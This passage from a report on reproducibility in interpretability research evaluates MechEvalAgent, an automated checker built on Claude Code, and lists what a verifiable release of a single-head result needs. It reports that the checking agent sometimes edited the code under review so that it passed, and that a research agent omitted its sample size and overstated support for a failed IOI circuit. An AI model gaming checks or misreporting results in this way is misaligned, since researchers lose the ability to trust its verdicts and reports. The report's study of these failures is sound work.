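Checks like these take people a long time. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a tool built to automate some of them. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read a project's plan, code and report, run the code, and fill in a pass-or-fail checklist. It tests whether a result reproduces by repeating the experiment from the plan and code in a new session that has no access to the report. Another agent then compares the outcomes.

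They applied it to 30 projects. Ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate known findings, ten were the same agent's work on open questions, and ten were repositories by human researchers.

One of the agent's replications studied how GPT-2 completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked. The reruns gave 0.72, outside the checklist's 5% tolerance. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used all the examples.

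The two values are statistically compatible. If each example supplies one pair of numbers, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85. The real fault is therefore the unreported sample size, because without it a reader would have thought 0.66 was far more precise than it was.

In another case, the agent claimed that its results strongly supported the IOI circuit it had found, but that circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion, which is plausible for such a well-known result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's groups of heads and credits the work to Anthropic, although it came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.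 A famous circuit is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can replicate research.

The human-written repositories also had problems. One lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

### How far to trust the automated judgements

Human experts filled in the same checklists and recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. The agent and the experts agreed on 86.4% of individual items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. When Bai and colleagues took away the agent's ability to run code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, mostly because the agent marked too many items as failures.

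Agreement above 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass. If the agent and the expert each passed 80% of items at random, they would agree on 68%. The agent ran three times and recorded a failure if it found one in any run, which increases the number of extra failures. Counting only failures found in at least two runs raised agreement to 89.4%. Some of the 51 extra failures may therefore be unstable judgements rather than problems the experts missed.

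The experts rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but there were only three of them, all had co-written the paper, and each project had a single reviewer. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the code it was supposed to check so that it could pass it. Bai and colleagues then added file restrictions and version control. MechEvalAgent looks useful for finding missing files and code that doesn't match the report, which a person can quickly confirm. Its verdict on whether a finding generalises deserves less trust, because one successful example is enough to pass that item.

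### What a checkable release contains

A reader needs the items below, as well as the code, to check a result for a single head. Each item would have prevented or exposed a problem described in this report.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model and revision, as loaded | In an agent's study of uncertainty, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium when another model failed to load. |
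| Package versions | A newer software stack changed one of Jacopin's main results from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights. |
| Weight processing | Dotsinski and colleagues describe TransformerLens as preserving the pretrained weights, but its older loader rewrites them by default. |
| Hook point | Earlier code by Jacopin read the residual stream after the feed-forward block instead of before it, and showed three active features whose true values were zero. |
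| Normalisation | The formula for HeadLens includes it in the appendix but not in the main text. |
| Prompts, token IDs and filtering code | Nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts in *Competition of Mechanisms* failed their own selection rule. |
| Lens weights | Checking an Attention Lens word list means retraining the lens, at around 100 GPU hours per head. |
| The exact intervention and its strength | "Ablation" meant multiplying attention by 5, and the poetry study gave no strength at all. |
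| Raw scores, with baselines and sample sizes | A correlation from 20 examples looked like one from the whole dataset. |
| Controls | Three name movers looked essential in a sweep, but averaging their outputs left the answer intact. |

The controls should include at least one test that could disprove the interpretation, such as the prompts suggested earlier for the Attention Lens reading of layer 9, head 8.

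Such a release would be small. One Attention Lens matrix takes about 154 megabytes at four bytes per number. The head's output at the last token is 768 numbers, and there are about 50,000 scores. With these files, a reader could repeat the multiplication on a laptop to see whether it gives the published words, then run GPT-2 small to check that the head produces the released output.
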